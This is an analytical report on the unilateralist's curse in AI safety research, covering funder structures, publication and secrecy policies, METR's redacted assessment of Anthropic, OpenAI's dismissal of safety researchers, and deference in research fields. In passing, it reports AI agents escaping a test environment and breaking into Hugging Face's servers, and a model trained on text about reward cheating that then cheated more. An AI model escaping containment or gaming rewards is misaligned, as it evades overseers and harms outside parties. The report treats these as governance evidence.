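Suppose every project needs a grant from a single funder, which judges projects as accurately as each of the five groups in the earlier example. The funder will approve 16% of harmful projects worth −1, no matter how many groups want to do them. This removes the unilateralist's curse, but the funder will also reject 16% of good projects worth +1, and no one else can fund them.

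A single funder also repeats its mistakes across projects. If it relies on a flawed threat model that overrates every project in a line of research by 1, it will fund half of the harmful projects in that line. The errors of many separate funders would partly cancel out across the field, as Karnofsky hoped the errors of many projects would.

The curse also arises among funders when several of them decide independently. A group can apply to each one, so its project goes ahead if the most optimistic funder approves it. With five funders, the harmful project finds a backer 58% of the time. If a project needs money from two of them, the figure falls to 18%. The last two columns of the table show the average value gained per project when half of all projects are good and when nine in ten are.

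| Who has to approve | Harmful project gets money | Good project is turned down | Average value, half good | Average value, nine in ten good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only funder | 16% | 16% | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Any one of five funders | 58% | 0.01% | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Any two of five | 18% | 0.3% | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Any three of five | 3% | 3% | 0.47 | 0.87 |

If good projects are common enough, five funders who act separately do better than one because they seldom miss a good project. This is probably true of most AI safety grants, such as those for student stipends or workshops. Among projects that researchers disagree about, good and harmful ones may be closer to equally common, in which case requiring a second approval helps a great deal.

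These figures assume that somebody always applies. In practice, at least one group must also think the project is good. When the project is harmful and five groups could do it, this happens 58% of the time. The harmful project then goes ahead 9% of the time with a single funder, 33% with five funders acting separately, and 10% if two of the five must agree. Requiring two funders to agree protects almost as well as having only one funder, and the field misses far fewer good projects than it would with one.

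A funder can also learn from other funders' refusals. Suppose that good and harmful projects are equally common. As with the five research groups, a project that only one of five independent funders likes is then almost certainly harmful. But funders usually refuse for other reasons, such as a small budget. If each funder also turns down half of the projects it likes for lack of money, and gives no reasons, a project that only one of the five agrees to fund has about a 45% chance of being good. That funder would learn much more if the others added a short note whenever they refused a project because they thought it would do harm.

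### How the main funders decide

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has long been the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A staff member investigates a proposal and recommends a grant, which more senior staff can reject. The donors can also refuse to fund a whole subject. In 2024, Good Ventures stopped funding several areas that Open Philanthropy's staff had supported, and the people working in them had to look for other donors. A project therefore needs approval from several people in turn, any of whom can block it.

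The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds for a few donors, chiefly the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Several recommenders each estimate how much good additional money would do at each organisation that applies. A computer program combines their estimates into a proposed list of grants, and the donors make the final decisions. The fund designed this process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that all of them mildly like.

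That design resembles the rule in which one approval is enough, so the curse could arise within a single funder. The risk depends on how good a project must look before a recommender is "excited" by it. If five recommenders each back anything that looks even slightly better than nothing, a harmful project worth −1 gets through 58% of the time. That falls to 8% if each backs a project only when their estimate is above 1.13, the best threshold for a group of five.

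The Long-Term Future Fund makes smaller grants, many of them to individuals. One of its managers investigates an application, other managers score it, and the fund pays if the average is high enough. Unlike a vote, an average reflects how strongly each manager feels. Suppose scores run from −5 to +5 and a grant needs an average of 2.5. If four managers give a project 4 and the fifth gives it −5, the average is 2.2 and the project isn't funded. A single manager can therefore block a grant the others favor, but only with a strongly negative score.

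There are fewer independent judgements than organisations, because the people who run these funds know one another and read the same arguments. Open Philanthropy has also given money to the Long-Term Future Fund. If funders shared half of the variance in their errors, the chance that at least one would back the harmful project would be 41%, compared with 58% if their errors were independent. But they would also be worse at catching one another's mistakes.

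Because of its size, Coefficient Giving has great influence over expensive projects, such as a new research institute that needs millions of dollars a year. It has less influence over a project that costs $50,000, which needs only one small donor who likes it, or over a researcher who already has an idea and can publish it without funding.

### Where a funder's reach ends

Charitable funders can't block a project that has enough support from elsewhere. Goodfire announced its disputed plan to train on a model's internals at the same time as a $150 million funding round, so a refusal from every charitable funder would not have stopped it. The leading AI companies pay for their own safety research. Leahy copied GPT-2 with computing power that Google gave him, and no funder was in a position to object.

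Refusing a grant may move a disputed project to a place where people are less likely to ask whether it does harm. If the project could be profitable, the researcher may take it to a company, which will judge it partly on whether it will make money.

The number of donors is also likely to grow. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported in early November that the company was preparing for what could be the largest stock market debut ever. Once shareholders can sell their shares, those who care about AI safety can fund projects themselves. If fifteen new donors joined the five funders in the example and each judged independently, a harmful project would find at least one backer 97% of the time and at least two 85% of the time. Requiring two backers, which worked well with five funders, would therefore provide little protection with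 twenty.

Donors who made their money at the same company would probably share many opinions, including a favourable view of that company's approach to safety. This would weaken the curse but make shared mistakes more likely. New donors could limit both problems by putting some of their money into a common fund with advisers from outside the company, at least for projects that other funders have rejected as harmful.

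### A cautious funder in biosecurity

In biosecurity, by comparison, one funder had much more control. People working to prevent catastrophic pandemics complained that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was in effect the gatekeeper for all of effective altruism's community-building on the subject. Its staff were especially cautious about dangerous information, even compared with some other experts in the field.

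Caution was reasonable because a detailed account of how a pathogen could kill most of humanity might help somebody make one. But senior specialists disagreed about what was too dangerous to discuss, and newcomers could learn the funder's view only in private conversations, which its staff had little time to hold. Newcomers therefore had to defer to judgements they could neither reproduce nor criticise, and some kept to a short list of approved ideas.

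Secrecy also made it harder to persuade people outside the field. One approved idea was to stockpile protective equipment. Powered respirators for 1% of the world's population, or 80 million people, would cost about $40 billion at $500 each and last only about five years. A government would want strong evidence before spending so much, but the strongest evidence was the detailed threat models that advocates felt unable to share. One sympathetic professor could not understand how advocates expected to solve a problem without discussing what it was.

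A grantmaker at another foundation thought that dangerous information only partly explained why funders said little. Writing also takes time, and funders wanted to protect their relations with donors and worried about publicity. These reasons seemed easier to address. Other suggestions were a written guide to what people could discuss, a person whom newcomers could ask, and a private forum with controlled access.

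In the model, a funder that requires an estimate above 1 will fund a project worth −1 only 2% of the time, but will also reject half of the projects worth +1. That may be acceptable in biosecurity, where a single publication could be disastrous. Alignment researchers have always argued about their threat models in public and have more sources of funding, so a funder this cautious would do less damage to their field but would also stop fewer harmful projects.

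### Early rules on publication

A laboratory, unlike a funder, can decide what happens to an idea after somebody has had it. In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results private by default. Its researchers would publish a result only after an explicit decision, usually because they expected a particular benefit for safety. MIRI also hoped that they would think more freely if they did not have to ask whether every idea was safe to share.

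By the end of 2020, MIRI had concluded that its private research had largely failed to progress as hoped. Secrecy prevented outsiders from finding the flaws earlier or judging whether the work was dangerous enough to hide, though it may not have caused the failure.

Conjecture, an alignment company that Leahy co-founded after his time at EleutherAI, later published a much more detailed policy. It covers only information that could speed up progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. This includes code or theories that help train models faster, and even the company's interest in a known technique, since revealing that interest could draw other people's attention to the technique.

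Staff label each project secret, private or public. They may discuss a secret project only with people on a written list, and a private one only with certain groups, such as the staff of another alignment organisation. Leahy is the coordinator and has access to every project. Anyone can ask for a new project to be secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal.

The company explained the need for such rules by calculating that if each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping all its secrets, the chance that all of them do is only 21%. The curse is another reason for them. If each of the 30 can publish an idea worth −1 and judges it separately, the chance that at least one favours publication is over 99%, compared with 16% if the coordinator decides for everyone.

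Under this policy, a project is much easier to make secret than to publish. Before the company publishes a private project, every member of the project team must agree, and so must a strong majority of trusted outsiders (the company was considering Yudkowsky and Christiano, among others). Suppose the team has five members, at least four of five outsiders must approve, and all ten people judge independently with the error rates used earlier. They would almost never publish a harmful paper, but they would also hold back a good one worth +1 about 65% of the time.

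This is the veto version of the curse, and to some extent the company chose it deliberately. It wrote that its policy was conservative because a leak could be catastrophic and nobody can take back public information, whereas a secret paper can still be published later. But a result is also lost if it stays secret until it is no longer useful. The 65% is too pessimistic, because colleagues who discuss a paper can correct one another's mistakes.

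In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (2023), Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues proposed a review process for larger AI companies. Staff from the safety and security teams would sit on a board that uses a standard questionnaire to examine papers and models for catastrophic risks before release. Companies would time-stamp withheld findings and store them in private repositories, and could give access to people with a good reason to see them. The time stamps might also help with the problem Kulveit's group had, since researchers who kept quiet could later prove they had the idea first.

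### What the large companies do now

Open publication used to be normal in AI, but this was changing by 2023. Wasil and colleagues noted that Anthropic said it rarely published capabilities research, to avoid speeding up the field. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had suggested that the industry might have to stop publishing its findings openly.

In April 2025, current and former staff told the Financial Times that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic, and that authors had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. The staff described this mainly as a way to protect the company's lead over competitors. The delay could also give people time to notice a danger, but a reviewer looking for commercial secrets may not look for dangers.

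OpenAI has policies on how employees handle sensitive information, and members of its safety teams also work with outside organisations. In October 2026, a public dispute arose over how the policies relate to that work.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company withholds some information about safety because malicious people could use it, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Instead of publishing everything, Anthropic gives outside evaluators deep access and lets them publish their conclusions. It says these evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

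This divides the gatekeeper's job between two parties. The company still decides what the public can see, but someone else can see more and tell the public whether the company's account is accurate.

A rule about publication does not restrict how a laboratory uses an idea internally. A laboratory could keep secret a method for training on a model's internals, so that no rival could copy it, and still use the method on its own models. This would prevent the harm of spreading the method but not the harm of using it, and outside researchers would not know to look for hidden deception.

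### Anthropic's redactions

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent about 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic let METR interview researchers and see both test scores for unreleased models and internal data on training. METR did not ask to use the models itself.

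Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public cannot fully check this conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to give its main conclusions and to disclose which ones depended on redacted evidence.

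The remaining evidence is much less certain. The main public analysis uses an index that combines many tests, and Brinsa reports that it showed scores rising about 1.9 times as fast as before. Other assumptions about how task difficulty varies give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that Anthropic also redacted its analysis of what might slow progress, which would help people judge whether AI progress will keep accelerating.

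Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If the information could do that, the evidence is an exfohazard, and informed people could disagree about whether releasing it would help or harm. Its release might show rival companies how to go faster, but it might also give governments and independent researchers a better warning of how little time they have to prepare.

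Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's policy on scaling up models safely, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. By Brinsa's account, he defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories speed up. A company would withhold a method that helps its rivals go faster whether it cared only about the public or only about profit, so the redactions alone are not evidence of which motive was stronger.

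Anthropic also invited METR in and did not stop it from publishing unwelcome findings, which is a little more evidence that the company was not only trying to protect its reputation. Chan and Huamani report that METR judged Anthropic's August risk report to have understated how fast the company's progress was accelerating.

The August report is harder to defend. Its public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the best estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was not false, but the danger of helping competitors does not explain it, because a rival would have learned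 nothing from "roughly two" about how to speed up its own research.

Small differences of this kind can matter when a company has set itself a limit. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but also finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the public version had less reason to suspect this.

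Redactions had caused less trouble in earlier work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from cases noted in the report. Sato listed the material missing from METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist, and said none of it had affected the conclusions. The November assessment probably differed because of its subject, since evidence about what makes a company's research faster is useful to anyone who wants to speed up their own.

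Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them because the alternative was not getting the assessment at all. He suggested that Congress demand the full version. A small group of legislators or officials with no stake in any AI company could then decide whether secrecy was justified, without giving the details to competitors. The group might leak the details or lack the expertise to evaluate the evidence, but the company would no longer be the only judge of what it should withhold.

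METR is more independent than an ordinary contractor. Chan and Huamani report that it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models and credit for using them. It still needs a company's permission to assess that company's models again, so readers who rely on METR's judgement are also relying on its willingness to risk losing access.

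### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over what it called a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not say publicly exactly what the three had done.

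Korbak, Wang and Balesni disputed this in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that they had acted within the working norms of the time, and denied being the source of a leak to the press. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes their allegation that OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied the allegation.

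Korbak had been METR's technical contact when OpenAI brought METR in to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak said he was told that he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning readable enough for people to monitor. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything.

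If OpenAI's account is right, the company was enforcing the kind of rule that prevents the curse. Among hundreds of researchers, someone will always think that sharing a particular secret would do more good than harm. Conjecture's policy also threatened immediate dismissal for intentional violations, even by senior leaders.

If the researchers' account is right, the company used such a rule against people who were helping outsiders check on it. Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers might have broken a written policy that colleagues routinely ignored, and a manager might have enforced it partly because of what the researchers had shared. Outsiders have no good way to decide between these possibilities without knowing what the policy said and what the researchers sent to whom.

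The effect on other employees depends only partly on who is right. Korbak and colleagues worried that people at OpenAI no longer knew what they could safely do. Suppose an employee is considering whether to share some information with an evaluator, and sharing it would be worth +1 to the world. An employee who shares whenever their estimate of its value is positive will share 84% of the time. If fear of dismissal makes them share only when their estimate is above 1, they will share half the time.

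When several employees know about a danger, the unilateralist's curse helps the public, because only one of them needs to report it. If three worried employees each have a 50% chance of reporting it and decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 88%. Leaks of dangerous methods become likely in the same way, so a company has good reason to treat reports and leaks differently. It can forbid staff to spread methods while guaranteeing that they may describe risks to a named evaluator.

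Clear written rules would also help. Under Conjecture's policy, each secret project had a list of who knew about it and which facts they could share. The policy distinguished mistakes from deliberate leaks, and under it nobody would lose their job for raising a concern in good faith unless they shared something particularly egregious. But it also let Leahy, who controlled the secrets, decide alone whether most leaks were deliberate, with only his reputation to restrain him.

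### When the gatekeeper has its own interests

The model of the curse assumes that every decision-maker wants to do what is best for the world. A philanthropic funder comes fairly close, although it may also care about its reputation and its friends. A company also cares about its profits, which can pull its decisions in opposite directions.

Suppose a company values its own gains and losses as much as the same amount of good or harm to the world. It would lose 1 by publishing evidence about its models, because competitors would benefit, and gain 1 by releasing a new product. The table shows how often it would make each kind of mistake if its estimates were as accurate as before.

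| What the company gains or loses by going ahead | Goes ahead when this is worth −1 to the world | Holds back when this is worth +1 to the world |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16% | 16% |
| Loses 1, as with revealing evidence | 2% | 50% |
| Gains 1, as with releasing a product | 50% | 2% |

A company can therefore be both too secretive about evidence and too quick to release products. When it withholds evidence, it acts like the very cautious funder in biosecurity, and its secrecy will stop almost all harmful publications. People who fear that safety papers speed up AI have some reason to welcome this, but much less reason to trust the company's judgement on a result that would embarrass it or a disputed method that would help sell its products.

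As in a race between rivals, better information would not solve this problem. A company that stands to gain 1.5 from a project worth −1 will go ahead even if it knows exactly how much harm the project does. An outside evaluator is therefore more useful if it can inform the public as well as the company.

### Rival laboratories

Even a laboratory with good judgment and good intentions cannot bind others when it refuses a project. Wasil and colleagues point out that if 90% of the groups trying to build AGI are very careful, the least careful 10% may be the most likely to build and release powerful models. They recommend that leading companies share less, so that careless groups find it harder to catch up. They add that this works only if the leaders are fairly responsible, since otherwise it concentrates power in irresponsible companies.

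If each of five companies would gain 1 from using a harmful method worth −1, at least one uses it 97% of the time, compared with 58% if they all care only about the common good. Researchers can also move between companies, so one whose employer refuses a project may find another company that permits it.

Publication review can make this worse by hiding refusals. When laboratories published freely, a company could notice that nobody had tried an obvious method and ask why. If four companies now consider the method, decide it is too dangerous, and keep their discussions secret, a fifth won't know that they rejected it. Warning the fifth company would be awkward, because the warning would reveal that the method exists and might work.

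Conjecture hoped that organisations with similar policies could talk more freely, because each would know how the others treated secrets. When two of them worked together on a secret project, the coordinators of both would have access to it. Coordinators at rival companies could in principle compare methods they had rejected, but each would be giving valuable information to a competitor.

An evaluator that works with several companies might pass warnings between them with less risk. METR had access to four of the largest developers in its pilot early in 2026. If such an evaluator saw that four companies had rejected a method as dangerous, it could tell a fifth that others had serious objections, without naming them or explaining how their versions worked. The companies would have to permit this in advance, and a company that wanted the profit more than it feared the harm could still ignore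 the warning.

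## What deference costs a research field

A company that learns that four rivals have rejected a method as dangerous has good reason to reject it too, provided the four decided independently. But if the second rejected it because the first had, and the others followed, the fifth company has much less evidence than it seems to have.

Economists call this an information cascade. Zollman (2025) explains in *Beliefs and Social Networks* that it can happen even when everyone reasons perfectly. Suppose that good and harmful projects are equally common, and that researchers announce one after another whether they support a project that is in fact good. Each has a private signal that is 75% accurate, and follows it when the evidence is otherwise balanced. If the first two oppose the project, their signals outweigh the third researcher's, so the third opposes it too, as does everyone after them. In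 a large field, everyone ends up rejecting the good project about 10% of the time. Fifteen researchers who voted without hearing one another would reject it only 2% of the time.

In laboratory versions of this game, groups waste information in roughly the way the theory predicts. But Zollman notes that some participants stick to their private information when the theory says they should follow the others, and that this helps the people who come after them. A stubborn researcher can therefore be useful to a field even when the majority is more likely to be right.

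### How influence changes a group's estimates

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with 144 students in Zurich. In groups of 12, they answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. They answered each question five times, and between answers they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing, depending on the question. They earned money for accuracy but not for agreeing with each other.

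When the students saw other people's answers, their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The truth also tended to end up closer to the edge of the range of estimates, so the group's agreement could mislead an outsider who asked for its advice.

Losing diversity isn't harmful in itself. If errors are squared, any set of estimates obeys the rule

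group's error = average individual error − diversity

Suppose a project is worth −1, and two researchers value it at −2 and +1. Their average is −0.5, so the group's squared error is 0.25. The average individual squared error is 2.5, and the diversity (the variance of the estimates) is 2.25. If both researchers adopt the average, the diversity falls to zero and the average individual squared error falls to 0.25, while the group's estimate is no worse. The optimist, who would have started the harmful project alone, now holds back. But a newcomer who asks both researchers and hears −0.5 twice cannot tell that their estimates were once three points apart, and so gets no warning that they were unsure.

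Influence can even make a group more accurate. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, describes an experiment, first published in 2017, in which 1,360 people recruited online estimated quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar and could revise their answers twice. Some participants were placed in networks of 40, where either everyone had the same number of contacts or one randomly chosen person had far more than anyone else. In both kinds of network, participants saw the average answer of their contacts before revising. A control group revised without seeing anyone's answers.

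In the equal networks, the spread of estimates fell by 43%, but the group's average became more accurate, with 10% less error. This is probably because people with accurate first estimates changed them less, so the others' estimates moved closer to the truth. The control groups' averages did not improve significantly. Becker argues that Lorenz and colleagues had too few participants to detect an improvement of this size.

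In the networks with a central person, the group followed that person. The error of the group's average fell by 43% when the central person's first estimate pulled the group towards the truth, and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away.

Equal influence is not always best. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. When a few people's first guesses were far too high, groups did better if influence was concentrated, because a simple average gives those guesses too much weight. When the guesses were spread more evenly, groups did better with equal influence.

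Deferring to the influential centres of alignment research will help if the people there judge projects better than others do. But researchers rarely get to check whether their most influential colleagues were right about a disputed project, whereas experimenters who ask people to guess a number of sweets can count them. A field can therefore keep following someone who makes its judgments less accurate.

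### When the decision is yes or no

Social influence is riskier when people vote on whether to go ahead than when they estimate a number. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021), in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, ran 60 trials in which 20 people answered a two-choice question, saw how the others had voted, and voted again. The share of correct votes rose by an average of 9.3 percentage points in groups whose majority was right at first, and fell by 6.3 points in groups whose majority was wrong. In one group, support for the wrong answer grew from 53% to 74%.

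This happens because people who already agree with the majority seldom switch, so most who change their minds join it. Participants in this experiment saw only votes, and a discussion that brought out a new fact might have done better. But Becker and colleagues show that exchanging numerical estimates can cause the same problem. Suppose a project is worth −1 and five groups value it at +2, +1.5, +1, −0.2 and −0.3, an average of +0.8. After talking, they all settle on +0.5. Their average is now closer to the true value, but the vote has gone from 3–2 in favor of the harmful project to 5–0.

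If five groups make independent errors of the size assumed throughout this report, their initial majority is right 97% of the time, so their influence on one another will usually strengthen a correct decision. Influence is more dangerous when a shared threat model or shared incentives have made the majority unreliable. In both cases, a unanimous vote after discussion is weaker evidence than it appears. Becker and colleagues conclude that a group that has to vote does best if its members stay independent, which is a reason to record everyone's opinion before they talk.

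### Why a field might back the weaker approach

Even a field that knows which approach is most promising should not always put everyone on it. The philosopher Philip Kitcher made this argument in his 1990 account of the "division of cognitive labour". Each additional researcher adds less to an approach than the last, so some would do more good on an approach they consider worse.

If everyone in a field defers to the majority about what to work on, this can lower the field's chance of solving a problem, even when the majority is right about which approach is better. Suppose ten groups want to solve a problem. One approach has a 60% chance of being workable and another has a 30% chance, independently of the first. If an approach is workable, each group that tries it has a 50% chance of finding the solution. With all ten groups on the better approach, the chance that at least one solves the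 problem is about 60%. If four of them move to the other approach, it rises to about 71%.

Kitcher's argument fits research in which a failed approach only wastes time. A project whose value is disputed might also do harm. In the example, the second approach adds about 11 percentage points to the chance of a solution. If the harm from pursuing it would exceed about a tenth of the benefit of a solution, the field should not pursue it. The argument is therefore strongest for variety in threat models and in ways of checking a method, and weakest for methods that become dangerous once anyone shows that they work.

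Zollman (2007) used a computer model in *The communication structure of epistemic communities* to study how a field loses variety. In the model, doctors choose between an old drug that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time, but they are uncertain of the new drug's success rate. Each doctor prescribes whichever drug seems better, then sees their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. If an unlucky run of results makes every doctor return to the old drug, nobody collects any more evidence about the new one, so the mistake becomes permanent.

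In this model, groups in which everyone shared results with everyone else agreed sooner but were more likely to choose the worse drug. When each doctor had only two contacts, unlucky results spread slowly, so someone was more likely to keep testing the new drug until the others learned it was better.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a wider range of assumptions and found that this benefit is usually small or absent. With ten doctors, it was below two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and it was gone by 52.5%. With 100 doctors and the original success rates, the fully connected network settled on the better drug 99.12% of the time, compared with 100% for the sparse network. But the sparse network took an average of 1,977 rounds to agree, compared with 20 for the fully connected one.

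Having fewer contacts helped only when the problem was hard because the group was small, results were scarce, or the two options were almost equally good. Alignment research may well meet these conditions, since it is a fairly small field and Karnofsky puts the odds that a given project helps close to even. But Rosenstock and colleagues think it odd to respond to a shortage of evidence by sharing less of it, and they suggest better remedies. Some researchers can keep testing an option that looks worse, or researchers can require more data before abandoning an option.

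Both remedies keep the benefits of communication, but they require somebody to make a sacrifice. Zollman's 2025 review describes exploration as a public good, because everyone learns when one person tests an option that is probably inferior, while that person gives up the option that looks better. Researchers may therefore explore too little if left to themselves. A grant can solve this problem for a safe but unfashionable project. When researchers disagree about whether a project helps or harms, however, a grant may pay someone to take a risk on behalf of people who object to it.

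### Mistakes that produce no evidence

A field that wrongly approves a project may discover the mistake from the results, but it usually learns nothing from abandoning a good one. If a shared threat model lowers each of five groups' estimates by 0.5, a majority will reject a good project worth +1 about 17% of the time.

Philosophers of science often use research on stomach ulcers as an example. In the early 20th century, some doctors thought bacteria caused ulcers and others blamed excess acid. By mid-century, most researchers had dropped the bacterial explanation and were studying acid. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium caused most cases. Nobody had banned research on bacteria, and the field eventually corrected itself, but patients went decades without better treatment.

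This asymmetry also distorts researchers' view of their field's record. Critics can point to harmful projects that went ahead, but nobody can list the good ones that researchers talked each other out of. Researchers who learn only from visible mistakes will tend to become more cautious over time, even if they were already cautious enough.

Some disputes about alignment depend on facts that an experiment could establish. Nanda defends research on training with a model's internals partly because nobody can learn whether a new detector still works after such training without trying it. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 also produced evidence about misuse that the company could not have collected by keeping every version private.

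Doing a project may never settle whether it helped. Companies have trained models with RLHF for years, and researchers know much more about how it works and fails than they did in 2017. They still disagree about its effect on the world, because that depends on how fast AI would have advanced without it. Experiments are much better at showing whether a method does what its designers hoped than at measuring its effect on a race between companies. The argument for learning by doing is therefore strong when people disagree about how a technique behaves, but weak when they disagree about how society will respond to it.

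Researchers may also learn too late that a project was a mistake. A doctor who tries a worse drug harms a few patients and can then go back to the old one. If a project spreads a dangerous method, researchers may discover the mistake only through the damage it causes.

### What newcomers do not hear

Researchers who defer often keep their doubts to themselves, so newcomers lack the arguments they need to form their own views. One alignment researcher reported knowing someone who left a safety organisation partly because they had come to believe that building safe and competitive AI was too difficult. Another person admitted privately that they had little idea how their own research would eventually help but, as far as the researcher knew, had not written this publicly.

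Suppose 20 of the 50 researchers in a field doubt its main plan, but only two of them say so. A newcomer may conclude that 96% of the field supports the plan, when the true figure is 60%. If the newcomer defers to this apparent agreement, the plan will look even more popular to the next newcomer.

Private discussion can also leave two groups of experts working from different assumptions. The same researcher had already read a small sample of unpublished documents on AI policy, in which policy researchers assumed that a reasonable investment in safety research would be enough to make advanced AI safe, so the main task was to stop companies from cutting corners. Technical researchers were by then discussing whether any feasible investment would be enough. If not, governments might have to limit AI development itself. The policy researchers could not correct a false assumption if the people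 who knew it was false discussed it without them.

Some secrecy is still justified, since instructions for building a weapon are dangerous even if students would learn from them. The case for hiding threat models from AI systems is weaker. Researchers at Anthropic found that training a model on text claiming that AI systems cheat to earn rewards made it cheat more. But they used up to 150 million tokens of such text, far more than a few people could write about one danger, and the company's standard later training removed the effect. That evidence might justify caution about a new and especially terrible threat, but it doesn't justify silence about ordinary disagreements over whether a project helps.

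Researchers who censor themselves also get little feedback. One researcher who decides case by case what to publish expected never to know whether the decisions were right. The researcher found this stressful but still preferred it to a rule of publishing everything or nothing. A field can reduce the burden on newcomers by publishing the general reason for a decision, such as a fear of speeding up AI, and withholding only the technical detail.

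### Agreement shaped by money and status

Deference spreads the influence of whatever shaped the majority's opinion, including the majority's own interests. If a job at a leading company, a grant or an invitation depends on holding acceptable views, people who want one may express those views without believing them. Anyone who defers to the consensus is then deferring partly to whoever hands out the rewards. The risk is greater when a few funders pay for much of a field.

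*A normative theory of luck* describes how deference can reinforce itself. People may follow popular opinion because they think others know more or because they feel uncomfortable standing out. Either way, the opinions they express can differ from what they privately think, and a choice's popularity becomes a poor guide to its quality. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* reports that incentives to pursue one's own success make people conform more and worsen the group's decisions.

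Ambition can also work against conformity. Kitcher thought the desire for credit might spread scientists over more approaches, since someone who works on a neglected one has fewer rivals to share the credit with if it succeeds. This works only if the field eventually finds out who was right and rewards them. Researchers who correctly oppose a harmful project cannot expect that credit if the project never happens.

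If career incentives made everyone at the leading companies too optimistic about RLHF, as Ngo suspects, a critic with different incentives would have been more useful than several more colleagues. Those incentives may bias the critic too, for instance if their organisation raises money by warning of disaster. It makes sense to give extra weight to people who reach conclusions against their own interests, such as an employee who argues against their company's main product or a campaigner who defends it.

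### Can researchers think alone and act together?

Bostrom and colleagues advise people to "comply in action, defy in thought", which is meant to avoid most of these problems by keeping people's opinions independent. A commenter on *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* recommended this kind of compromise but thought it would be difficult in practice, because someone worried about unilateral action will want to suppress intellectual disobedience.

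The compromise suits a country deciding whether to release particles to cool the planet, because its scientists can argue for years without releasing any. Alignment researchers can't separate discussion from action so clearly. They may have to train a model with a method to find out whether the method hides deception. They have to write an idea down for colleagues to judge it, and the document can leak. Even private thinking can produce a way to make AI more capable, as it did at the retreat where Kulveit's group decided to publish nothing.

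People who conform in their actions may lose the chance to test their own beliefs. Weatherall and O'Connor (2023), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, model scientists who, other things being equal, prefer to act as their neighbours do. Such a scientist might privately believe that the unpopular option is better and still choose the popular one. If the only way to learn about the unpopular option is to try it, no one gains any evidence from that scientist about whether the belief is right.

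Small steps can restore part of the boundary. Suppose a field thinks a project has a 30% chance of being worth +1 and a 70% chance of being worth −1. Its expected value is −0.4, so the field would vote to abandon it. The field could instead run a pilot and continue only if the result suggested the project was more likely than not to be good. The table compares the expected value of this approach with that of abandoning the project at once. The pilot's own effects add to those of the full project.

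| Accuracy of the pilot's result | Pilot's own effect, as a share of the full project's | Expected value of running it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | +0.18 |
| 90% | 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 5% | +0.03 |
| 60% | 5% | −0.02 |

An accurate, well-contained pilot is worth running even though most people expect the project to do harm. If the pilot does half as much good or harm as the full project, the benefit of running it disappears. If it is only 60% accurate, even a favourable result would leave the project more likely to do harm than good, so the pilot could not change the field's decision.

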